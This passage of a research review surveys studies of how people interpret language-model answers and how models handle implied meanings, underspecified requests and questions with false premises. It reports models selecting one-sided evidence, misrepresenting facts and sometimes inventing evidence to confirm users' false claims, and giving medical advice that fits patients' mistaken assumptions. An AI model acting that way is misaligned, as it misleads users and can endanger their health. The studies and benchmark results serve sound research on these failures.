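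These experiments show that people draw inferences from missing hedges, but the results don't fully separate misreading the wording from relying too much on the model. Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely the answer was to be correct. A reader who thinks "it sounds very sure" could give the same estimate as one who thinks "it sounds unsure, but these systems are usually right", though only the first has misjudged what the wording conveys.

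A reader can correctly understand a model's stated confidence and still be misled. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that the models' confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. If answers given with 90 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time, a reader who believes the 90 percent figure will trust those answers too much, even though they understood it correctly.

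Across the experiments, people were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at picking out the correct ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence. This is mainly evidence that people trusted the answers too much. Readers might reasonably infer that a person with more to say knows more, but nobody asked these readers what they thought the length showed.

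### Doubt, explanations and links

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 404 people. Participants who saw a model express uncertainty about medical questions relied less on its wrong answers and answered more accurately, particularly when the model wrote in the first person. This doesn't show that participants who saw no such uncertainty had misread anything. They may have noticed that an answer was unhedged and believed it.

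Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, turned to explanations and sources. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, then ran an experiment with 308 others. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta, which was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, with three clickable sources, with both or with neither. This is how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

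| Theta's answer came with | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Explanations increased agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Not all of the high agreement with wrong answers reflects reliance on Theta. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so many participants would have picked the wrong answer unaided. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

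The experiment measured over-reliance, but participants' comments also show mistaken inferences about what missing links meant. One wrote that an answer without links was a "red flag" and that perhaps "something is wrong or can't be found". Twenty-nine people said they had gone against Theta because it gave no sources. This might be sensible with a human adviser, who would probably mention good sources if they had them. But the researchers had decided at random whether to show the links, so answers without them were no more likely to be wrong.

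Users can also wrongly infer from a link that the answer came from the linked source. A participant in the think-aloud study said that a citation implies "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". That would have been untrue of every linked answer in the later experiment, because the researchers took Theta's text from ChatGPT and attached three links chosen at random from those returned by Perplexity, a search engine built on language models. The linked sources were real and generally accurate, so people who opened them could still find good information.

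Users can also mistake a model's explanation for a description of how it reached its answer. Nine of the 16 people in the think-aloud study read ChatGPT's explanations at least partly this way, some of them referring in particular to step-by-step solutions to maths problems. But a convincing argument for an answer need not describe the process that produced it. Kim and colleagues made Theta's explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The explanation might contain good evidence about lungs or platypuses, but it didn't describe how Theta had chosen its answer. Several of the participants who knew more about language models didn't believe that explanations showed how a model had reached its answer. One pointed out that models learn to produce text that looks like an explanation because people find it useful.

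Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which means only about half live there. People agreed with the self-contradictory explanations 70 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the consistent ones. So some people noticed the problem, but most still gave the wrong answer.

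### Findings that grow in the summary

A summary of research can turn a result about one group of patients into a claim about everyone by changing the tense or leaving out "some". *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It counted a finding as broadened if the summary dropped a quantity or a restriction to particular people, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation.

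One abstract reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It also specified the doses and the patients' other treatments. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the comparison with a placebo, the doses and the 26-week period.

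How often this happened depended heavily on the model. In summaries of 100 medical abstracts, Llama 3.3 introduced a broader claim 57 to 73 times, depending on the prompt, ChatGPT-4o did so 48 to 61 times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 8 to 26 times. Telling DeepSeek not to introduce inaccuracies raised its count from 29 to 67, but the same instruction lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 14 to 8. The odds of containing a broad claim were nearly five times as high for summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for summaries that experts had written of the same medical articles for a journal.

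These figures describe the texts, not how readers understood them. Someone who reads and believes that dulaglutide is safe and effective for young people has understood the summary correctly, but the summary claims more than the abstract did. Some of the broader claims may still be true, because Peters and Chin-Yee only compared them with the original wording and did not check whether the evidence supported a wider conclusion.

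Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested how people interpret generics, which are general statements with no word such as "some" or "most". An example is "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". The researchers asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to judge 18 research conclusions, each worded as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". Participants rated how credible each conclusion was and how widely it applied, from only the people studied to all people. The researchers also put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 100 separate chats.

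Laypeople thought that generics applied more widely and were more credible than most of the scientists did. This suggests that a generic such as "statins reduce the risk" can convey a wider claim to a patient than to the scientist who wrote it, and a model that repeats the sentence passes on the misunderstanding. The models gave even higher ratings than laypeople, although Peters and colleagues had predicted that laypeople would give the highest. If a model's ratings show what it means by a sentence, there is no sign that patients read more into the sentence than the model does. Peters and colleagues doubt that the ratings show this, and treat them as stable patterns in the models' output rather than as beliefs.

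### One good answer as evidence of another

People also use the answers they can check to judge the ones they can't. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of people seeing a model get something right or wrong and forming expectations about where else it would succeed. The researchers could predict these expectations, but the models' actual performance often didn't match them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

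For example, suppose a weak model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. Its failures are obvious, so people trust it with only 10 of the questions, and it gets 9 right. A stronger model answers 80 correctly and impresses people so much that they trust it with 60, and it gets 48 right. Users of the stronger model therefore act on 12 wrong answers, compared with 1 for the weaker model.

Among people, abilities tend to go together, so someone who can define a metaphor can usually recognise one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes research by Mancoridis and colleagues in which models often passed one test of a concept but failed another that would be easy for a person who understood it. Ruth could check that the chatbot had multiplied the rice correctly for thirty people, but she would learn little from this about whether it had considered the curry paste.

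This mistaken inference is about the model's abilities rather than the meaning of an answer, so it belongs with over-reliance. Vafa and colleagues' results for particular models are now out of date. Current models get far more benchmark questions right, but that alone doesn't show whether their remaining errors occur where people expect them.

### Are users just saving effort?

A busy person may accept an answer simply because checking takes time and most answers are good enough, without inferring anything from the wording. Much of what Kim and colleagues found in the experiment with Theta fits this explanation. Of their 308 participants, 189 never opened a link in any of the four tasks that offered them. People who did open one spent 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who didn't, and when Theta was wrong, they answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared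 with 24 percent. But everyone received the same $3.75, so a participant who wanted to finish quickly had little reason to click.

Deferring to the model can also be sensible. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's answer was right 39 percent of the time.

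Saving effort doesn't explain everything, however. People responded very differently to "I am sure that the answer is A" and "I am not sure that the answer is A", which take about equally long to read, so they were interpreting the words. The effect of length is more ambiguous. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that people read shallowly and use length as a quick substitute for quality, but even then they are inferring something from the length. Similarly, a reader who skips the links to save effort can still be wrong about why they are there.

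Experiments could separate these explanations in several ways:

1. Ask participants first how confident the answer sounded, or what its links showed, and only then how likely it was to be correct. People who misread the wording would go wrong on the first question. People who only trust too much would answer the first question correctly and overestimate on the second.
2. Pay participants for accuracy and give them an easy way to check. If they had been saving effort, they should now check more and make fewer errors. A misreading should survive the payment when participants have only the text to go on, because they don't know that there is anything to correct.
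3. Tell half of the participants how the researchers produced the wording, for instance that they added the links after the answer was written. A note like this takes seconds to read and makes checking no easier. If people's confidence drops when they see it, they had been treating the links as a sign of where the answer came from.

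## How well do models work out what users mean but do not say?

When Ruth wrote "It'd be lovely if it could be nut-free", the model had to work out how firmly she meant it. Researchers usually test this kind of inference by asking a model what a speaker in a short exchange meant. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, used 600 exchanges in which someone answers a yes-or-no question indirectly. In one, Esther invites Juan to a party on Friday and he replies that he has to work. A model passed this item if it rated the text as more probable when it ended "which means no" than when it ended "which means yes". Guessing would score 50 percent, and people averaged 86. Models trained only to predict text scored between 51 and 61 percent. Instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with suitable responses, closed much of the gap.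 OpenAI's instruction-tuned models scored just over 70 percent. GPT-4, which appears in a later version of the paper, scored 82 percent, and 86.5 percent with worked examples of the reasoning in its prompt.

### Newer models and harder material

In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) gave eight models 718 exchanges from the same collection. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 86 percent of the English ones right, matching the people in the earlier study. DeepSeek V4 Flash, also from 2026, got only 66 percent. The researchers had turned off or minimised both models' built-in reasoning, so either might do better in normal use.

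One study tested eight models on short stories written for the purpose and on scenes from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. Both sets covered humour, irony and remarks that break one of Grice's maxims. All eight models did worse on the television scenes, and Gemini's average in English fell from 99 to 87 percent. People found the scenes hard too. Ten native speakers of each language answered the same questions, and Gemini beat their average in five of the six comparisons. Most of the other models scored below the human average.

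A model can also score well without interpreting anything. Tests often check whether a model infers "not all" from "some". In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B picked the right conclusion for every item of this kind, even when the researchers withheld the sentence that implied it. On implied meanings taken from natural language use, every model except Llama 3.3 70B did worse than chance.

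*You Really Didn't Get That?* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions that depend on context. The questions use indirect and playful comments from Chinese social media, with five possible readings of each. Eight models averaged 69 percent when they were shown the preceding discussion and 30 percent when they were not. With the discussion, the best model scored 81 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 63 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 60 percent. People scored 91 percent on a sample of 300 questions.

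The ranking of the models is less reliable than the gap between models and people. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, scored highest, 18 points above GPT-5.5. The eight models had drafted the questions, which people then checked, and each model was scored only on questions drafted by the others. Scores depended heavily on which model drafted the questions. GPT-5.5 answered 96 percent of Qwen's questions correctly but only 31 percent of Llama 4 Maverick's.

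### The same question in different settings

Sarcastic comments are also some distance from what people usually type into a chatbot. Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, concentrated on everyday questions, which people often use to make requests, offers or complaints. "Have you done your homework?" is a rebuke when a stern father asks it of a daughter who is playing a video game. When a panicked student asks her classmates, it conveys that she hasn't done hers. Arai and Ren built their test as follows:

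1. They chose 30 everyday questions, and GPT-4o expanded these to 300.
2. For each question, GPT-4o wrote settings in which someone might ask it for a particular purpose, such as scolding, offering or apologising. It also wrote the comment that the question would convey there.
3. Each test item combined a question and one setting with five possible meanings. One was the meaning written for that setting, one was the question's ordinary meaning, and three belonged to other settings of the same question. The wording of the question therefore couldn't give away the answer.
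4. Sixty-two people answered the items. Arai and Ren kept the 819 items on which at least four out of five people agreed, and treated the agreed reading as correct.

The researchers then picked out 400 difficult items and gave them to twelve models. People averaged about 89 percent on these items, and guessing would score 20 percent.

| Model | Released | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 67% |
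| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 64% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 62% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | 45% |

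Most of the models scored near 60 percent, and GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o, which is fifteen months older. Asking the models to explain their choice made little difference for most of them.

The gap of more than 20 points between people and models comes partly from how Arai and Ren selected the items. They chose the 400 difficult items largely because people had disagreed with GPT-4o about them. On those items, the meaning GPT-4o had written matched people's reading only 27 percent of the time, so any model that interprets questions much as GPT-4o does was bound to score badly. On all 819 items, GPT-4o scored 82 percent. Selection also raised the human score, because at least four in five people had to agree on every item. The test is therefore better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models make than of how often they make them.

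One of two typical mistakes that Arai and Ren describe is seeing ill intent that isn't there. In one example, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself", apparently because of the word "confidently".

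The other mistake is to read too much into one detail. A parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People understood this as a request to turn down the volume and thought the parent was just embarrassed to be asking. A model interpreted it as an apology for not having considered the child's love of music, which is a possible reading given the sheepish expression.

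### Too literal, or too much

In both of these examples, the model read more into the words than people did. A model can also take words too literally. When Ruis and colleagues asked GPT-3 "Have you seen my phone?", it replied that it had, whereas a helpful person would have said where the phone was.

Which mistake is more common depends partly on the test. In the *PILAPS* results, the most common error was taking a remark literally. In the Chinese television scenes, literal readings made up 76 percent of the models' mistakes about irony, compared with 15 percent of people's. The models' figure combines all eight models, several of them small. The correct answer to an irony question is also usually non-literal, so these questions can't show much about a model that finds hidden meanings everywhere.

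Models can also read remarks too kindly. Hong and colleagues collected a comment on a news story about a person with Down syndrome becoming a lawyer. The comment mocked the event as political correctness, but DeepSeek V4 Pro explained it as a tribute to the lawyer's ability. Neither paper reports how often models interpret remarks as harsher or kinder than they were.

Telling models to read users less literally can lead them to read too much into what users say. When Cao and colleagues told models to think about the speaker's state of mind before answering, literal readings made up a smaller share of the errors. On the written stories, however, wrong non-literal readings made up a larger share. The model in Ruth's conversation took her to mean less than she did, but if it had been told to assume that users always mean more than they say, it might have removed the cream as well.

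People sometimes miss implied meanings too. Kang (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, asked 20 people questions about short passages with an implied or a literal meaning. They answered 92 percent correctly overall, but only 79 percent when a passage hinted at its meaning by describing a cause in a roundabout way, such as calling intruders "the reason behind the passing of the victims" instead of saying that they killed them. The models that answered the questions directly, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, also did worse on implied meanings than on literal ones.

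### Spelling out the intention

If a model tends to miss what users imply, a developer can try telling it what to look for. Asutosh Hota and Jussi Jokinen tested this in *Implicature in Interaction* with 30 messages that they wrote themselves. Ten implied a wish for information, ten implied a wish for guidance ("My laptop is slow and keeps crashing"), and ten mainly expressed a feeling ("I feel so relieved today").

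In the first experiment, 51 people and five models sorted the messages into these three groups. GPT-4o matched the most common human answer on 26 of the 30 messages, GPT-4 on 22, Mistral 7B on 16 and Llama 2 on 15. GPT-3.5 matched it on only 10, the number that guessing would give. On a typical message, about 72 percent of the people chose the most common answer, so GPT-4o matched it more often than an individual person usually did.

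In the second experiment, models answered each message with or without a short description of the kind of intention behind it. Eighty-four people then rated the replies from 1 to 5 for relevance and quality, without seeing the two versions side by side. Replies written with the description scored higher on both measures. The gain was 0.25 points in relevance and 0.40 in quality for messages that sought guidance, and 0.36 and 0.33 for expressions of feeling. The gains for messages that sought information were smaller and could have been due to chance, but the experiment didn't establish that the gains really differed between the three kinds of message.

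In the third experiment, 29 new participants chose between the two versions and preferred the reply written with the description 68 percent of the time. That figure doesn't estimate how often users in general would prefer such replies, because Hota and Jokinen used only ten pairs, drawn from those whose ratings had differed most in the second experiment. They also supplied the correct kind of intention in both experiments on replies. A chatbot would have to infer it, and might write a worse reply if it inferred the wrong one.

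Another approach is to describe how people interpret one another and leave the model to apply it. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, put a summary of either Grice's theory or relevance theory in the prompt. They compared this with asking for an answer alone and with asking the model to think step by step. With the summary of Grice, every model beat its better result from the two simpler prompts, by between 3.2 and 9.6 percentage points. Relevance theory helped all but one of the models. The benefit varied with the type of remark:

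| Type of remark | Effect of adding a theory |
|---|---|
| Irony | Largest gains |
| Indirect requests and similar hints | Smaller but consistent gains |
| Metaphor | Gains mainly in larger models |
| Remarks that break a maxim | Gains in larger models, mixed results in smaller ones |
| Polite deceit | No consistent effect |

Sato and colleagues checked whether putting any impressive-sounding theory in the prompt would help. They tried graph theory, which has nothing to do with conversation, and an invented theory that meaning depends mainly on how far apart the speakers are standing. None of these prompts beat the full summaries of the real theories, so the content of the summaries seems to matter. Naming a real theory without explaining it raised larger models' scores by only 1 to 3 points. Naming the invented one often worked better, so these small gains are poor evidence that models were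 applying Grice's theory.

Other results also favour explicit reasoning, mostly for weaker models. Arai and Ren told models to consider the question on its own, then the setting, then the possible meanings. On their full set of items, GPT-5 nano improved from 41 to 73 percent and GPT-5 mini from 71 to 81, while larger models barely changed. Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025), in *Understand the Implication*, trained small models on written explanations as well as correct answers. This raised their accuracy on indirect replies by about 11 points compared with training on answers alone. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that several models did better when they reasoned from Grice's maxims than when they answered in a single pass. But Gemini 3.5 Flash, the strongest model in *PILAPS*, did slightly worse with both of the reasoning prompts that Cao and colleagues tried.

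### Requests with nothing to recover

All of these methods assume that the user has a meaning in mind, but often the user hasn't decided. Ruth did mean that the dish must contain no nuts, so there was a right answer. But she may never have thought about whether she wanted the quantities in grams or in cups. If she hasn't, a model still has to use one or the other, and reasoning about her intentions won't show which to use.

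An underspecified request leaves out something the result depends on. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, give the example of a developer whose instructions for a travel chatbot cover its tone and forbid it to make bookings, but don't mention visas. When a user asks for a week's itinerary in China, the chatbot may or may not add a reminder to check the entry requirements. Either reply follows the instructions, but a traveller who needed the reminder and didn't get it could be refused entry.

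To see how models handle requirements that users leave unstated, Yang and colleagues wrote 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining code and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and each requirement appeared in the same number of prompts. They then checked the outputs of GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, mostly with another language model whose judgments matched people's about 96 percent of the time.

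Models met a requirement less often when it was left unstated, by 22.6 percentage points on average. Even so, in 41 percent of cases the model met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. This share was 71 percent for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and 23 percent for those that apply only in some circumstances, such as warning about the weather. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to follow common formatting preferences, while special cases are harder to predict.

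These successes don't require the model to understand the user. A model that opens every answer with a summary will satisfy users who wanted one but forgot to ask, and will give them the impression that it knew what they wanted. An update to the model can remove this habit. When prompts didn't ask for answers that were easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely to give them than the May version. Across all the updates that Yang and colleagues studied, large drops were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

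Performance fell by as much as 19 percent as prompts listed more requirements, so stating everything isn't a complete solution. The figures also depend on which requirements the researchers tested. GPT-4o helped to compile these, and the researchers kept each one that at least one of three people thought important. The 41 percent therefore measures how often models' default behavior met requirements a user might reasonably have, and newer models will have different defaults.

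*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) summarises earlier research in which models sometimes responded to underspecified requests by hedging, refusing or asking for clarification instead of guessing the missing details. When the user hasn't decided on those details, asking is better than guessing because it gives her a chance to decide.

### From choosing a reading to acting on it

In most of these experiments, a model chooses a meaning from a list. This gives it help that a chat doesn't, because the list shows that there is something to interpret and contains the right answer. Ruth's model might have picked "The dish must contain no nuts" over "She would prefer no nuts", or at least compared the two, if it had been shown both. In the chat, it received her remark along with a recipe to scale up, and nothing drew attention to the choice. Arai and Ren accept that multiple choice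 is only an approximate test of the ability to reply appropriately.

The experiments by Hota and Jokinen suggest that a model may recognize a user's intention without always using it in its reply. GPT-4o identified the intention behind 26 of the 30 messages when asked to classify them. If it also used that knowledge whenever it replied, giving it a description of the intention should have improved its replies little. Yet the description improved ratings across the models as a group, with no clear sign that GPT-4o benefited less than the others. This conclusion is tentative because the study was small and might have missed a difference between models. The description may also have improved the replies in some other way, such as by making them more focused.

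*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) compares understanding and speaking more cleanly, using a game in which one player gives a clue to a number on a scale between two opposites and another guesses the number. For a target of 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), one clue was "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76. The best models guessed about as accurately as people. The researchers then added explicit calculations of how a listener would interpret each clue, using the rational speech act model. These didn't noticeably improve the models' guesses, but they significantly improved their clues. So a model that interprets well may still have room to improve at choosing its own words.

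The people's guesses were also more spread out than the models'. A wide spread shows that a phrase could reasonably mean several things. A model that settles too quickly on one reading has less reason to ask what the user meant.

When models choose a user's meaning from a list, their scores can also make them look worse than they are in practice. A model that wrongly reads "Could you possibly fix this?" as sarcasm may still fix the problem, as the user wanted. The scores can also make models look better than they are. If a model picks the right reading 90 percent of the time and acts on it in 80 percent of those cases, it does what the user meant, for the right reason, only 72 percent of the time, but it would score 90 percent on a test that only measures whether it picks the right reading.

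Researchers could measure the whole process by giving participants a private goal, such as feeding a guest with a severe allergy, letting them write their own requests, and checking whether the replies meet the goal. Ruth's shopping list would fail that check, even though she thanked the model for it.

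## What happens when a question takes something false for granted?

When Ruth wrote "Now that the nuts are out, how long will the leftovers keep?", the model's answer was three days. That may be right about storage, but it gave her no reason to think again about the curry paste, and she could easily have taken it as confirmation that the nuts were out.

### How an answer confirms a premise

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, illustrate the problem with two people. Peter believes that France has a king. He asks Mary, who knows that it doesn't, "How old is the king of France?" If Mary answers "65", Peter will think that she believes in the king too. His reasoning could go like this:

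1. Peter's question presupposes that there is a king. He asks only about the king's age.
2. Mary supplies an age. Her reply fits his question, and people usually take a fitting reply as a sign that they have been understood.
3. An age makes sense only if there is a king. Peter assumes that Mary is cooperating, so she would have objected if she knew that there was none.
4. He concludes that she shares his belief, and from then on he treats the king as common ground.
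5. His next question, perhaps about the king's children, builds on the same premise.

Peter started with his own belief and now seems to have someone else's support for it, although nobody has checked it. With a chatbot, the third step is weak because a model's failure to object is evidence for a premise only if the model usually objects to false ones.

Questions with false premises are fairly common. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) read 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found a false premise in about 13 of them. In a well-known set of questions from a Reddit forum, the share is about a quarter. Experts ask such questions too. In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) looked at 48 questions that language-technology researchers had asked about papers in their own field and that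 couldn't be answered from the papers. A quarter had a false premise.

A model's answer gives little sign that the question contained a false premise. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on 1,000 of the Reddit questions, half of them with false premises, and checked whether a model's confidence in its answer distinguished the two halves. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, confidence scored between 0.49 and 0.58. The models answered questions with false premises as fluently as the others.

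### One claim at five strengths

A user can assume something tentatively or insist on it. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested how much this matters. They collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, some true and some false, and put each into five requests of increasing strength. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile. (It lies to the west.)

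| Strength | What the user writes about the Sphinx |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Asks the model to verify whether it lies east of the Nile |
| Mild | Has heard that it lies east of the Nile and asks to know more |
| Unequivocal | Calls this widely accepted and asks for further evidence |
| Writing request | Mentions credible sources and asks for help with an article confirming it |
| Writing demand | Tells the model to compile a report confirming it |

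The researchers gave the requests to six models, once with built-in reasoning on and once with it off or set to a minimum. They tested five of the models around December 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in January 2026, so all six now predate the current generation. Another language model judged whether each response agreed with the claim, disagreed or did neither, and its judgements closely matched those of three people on a sample of about 400.

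Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Even with reasoning on, the models failed to challenge between 26 and 42 percent of the false claims. Those averages include the neutral requests, which presuppose nothing. Without them, the range is 29 to 47 percent. This is how often the models rejected false claims with reasoning on:

| Model | Neutral | Unequivocal | Writing demand |
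|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 75% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 76% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79% | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79% | 68% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 79% | 63% | 30% |

The results in the last column are the most striking but also the hardest to interpret, because someone who demands a report confirming a claim has given the model an instruction as well as a premise, and a model that complies may be following the instruction. The unequivocal requests are closer to an ordinary question from a mistaken user, and in response to those the models left between a quarter and a little over a third of the false claims unchallenged.

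To find out what goes wrong, Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim, along with the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. The reasoning expressed some doubt in 57 percent of the responses. In 82 percent of those cases, the model then made small errors while collecting evidence for the claim, built on the errors, and gave the user a confident answer.

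In 43 percent of the failures, the model picked out supporting evidence, left out evidence against the claim or misrepresented facts. In about 12 percent it invented evidence, almost always in response to the two kinds of writing request. The researchers call some of this deceptive. The texts show one-sided selection, but they don't establish an intention to mislead. A person told to write a report confirming a claim might select evidence in much the same way.

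Reasoning also made the models less likely to take a neutral position, which helped when the claim was clearly true or false but mostly hurt when the evidence was mixed. On mixed evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a suitably neutral answer 19 percent of the time without reasoning and 5 percent with it.

### Patients' questions

In medicine, a false premise can affect whether someone seeks treatment. In *Cancer-Myth*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked three cancer specialists to rate how language models and a patient-support website's social workers answered 25 questions from the site. The specialists gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 4.1 out of 5 and the social workers 3.2, but noticed that the models often didn't correct a patient's misconception. In one question, a woman's companions have told her that her lymphoma is too advanced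 to treat, and her child asks what to expect. A model described palliative care without mentioning that doctors can treat advanced lymphoma and sometimes cure it.

Zhu and colleagues then built a larger test. They collected 994 myths about cancer and had language models write patients' questions that took the myths for granted. They kept questions that a model had answered without correcting the myth, and specialists checked that the premises were false, which left 585 questions. GPT-5 fully corrected the premise in 42.1 percent of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41.4 percent and Claude 4 Sonnet in 40 percent. The models did especially badly when a question assumed that no treatment existed or that a side effect was inevitable.

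These figures aren't estimates of how often models correct false assumptions in ordinary patients' questions. The researchers chose questions that earlier models had failed, and they counted a partial correction as a failure. An answer might get no credit if it included the fact that some patients avoid a permanent colostomy bag but was otherwise about living with one.

Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MedRedFlag*, measured that kind of half-correction directly. From about 33,000 exchanges on a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer people's questions, they picked out 1,103 in which the clinician had corrected an assumption and steered the patient away from the question as asked. In an example modelled on these posts, a woman with diabetes has a red, injured toe and asks how best to take out a splinter. She urgently needs someone to examine the toe and shouldn't dig in it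 herself.

The researchers gave 100 of the questions to five models. They gave each response one score for whether it addressed any of the false assumptions and another for whether it also gave the patient what she had asked for, such as instructions for removing the splinter.

| Model | Addressed a false assumption | Still accommodated one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
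| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% |

The two figures for GPT-5 add up to 161 percent, so at least 61 of its 100 responses did both. In the splinter example, the response included a warning that she should not remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, followed by instructions for removing it safely. Physicians read ten responses in which GPT-5 had addressed a false assumption, and in three of them no more than 5 percent of the text was about that assumption.

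This is a strict standard, because a single instruction counted as accommodation however strong the warning before it. Some questions also contained several false assumptions, and a model could correct one while accommodating another. No patients read the responses, so nobody knows how many would have followed the warning rather than the instructions. Still, the results show a weakness in tests that look only for a correction, because GPT-5 did well by that measure even though most of its responses gave advice that fit the false assumption.

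### Does a model that knows the fact correct the question?

Lachenmaier and colleagues tested whether a model answered direct questions about a fact correctly before judging its response to loaded questions. The facts were positions that four German parties had published before the 2024 European elections. For each position, they asked a direct question in two forms, one with the correct answer "yes" and one with the correct answer "no". They then asked loaded questions that assumed the opposite position. One asked whether voters resented the fact that the far-right party AfD did not support permanent border controls within the EU. The AfD actually supported them.

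The researchers asked each question three times. A model that got all six direct answers right probably knew the party's position, while a model that got none or one right probably believed the opposite.

GPT-4o rejected the false premise in 38 percent of its answers to the loaded questions and accepted it in 41 percent. The other answers were too vague to classify. GPT-4o corrected the user much more often when it had the relevant knowledge. Where all six of its direct answers were right, it rejected the false premise all three times for 53 percent of the loaded questions, and for the rest it did so inconsistently or not at all. Where it seemed to believe the opposite, it accepted the premise all three times for 85 percent.

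The smaller Mistral 7B most often accepted the premise all three times, even when it had answered every direct question correctly. Llama 3 8B mainly gave vague answers, regardless of how it had answered the direct questions. A companion study, *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025), varied the expressions that carried the false premise, the sentences around them and the probability of the scenario. The models it tested also often failed to reject the premise.

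These models date from 2024 and answered in German, and some may have finished training before the parties published their positions. The researchers also collected responses to loaded questions with true premises but didn't analyse them, so GPT-4o's rejections could partly reflect a general tendency to object. It was more likely to reject false statements about the AfD than about other parties, even when its direct answers suggested that it had little information about the AfD's position.

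### The cost of correcting

The obvious remedy is to tell models to watch for false premises. Zhu and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. One used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that work best. The other had several copies of GPT-4o discuss the case as doctors, with one more copy added to look for mistaken assumptions. They tested both on the 585 questions with false premises and on 150 questions in which the specialists had found none.

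| System | False premises corrected | Sound questions wrongly corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% → 68% | 12% → 41% |
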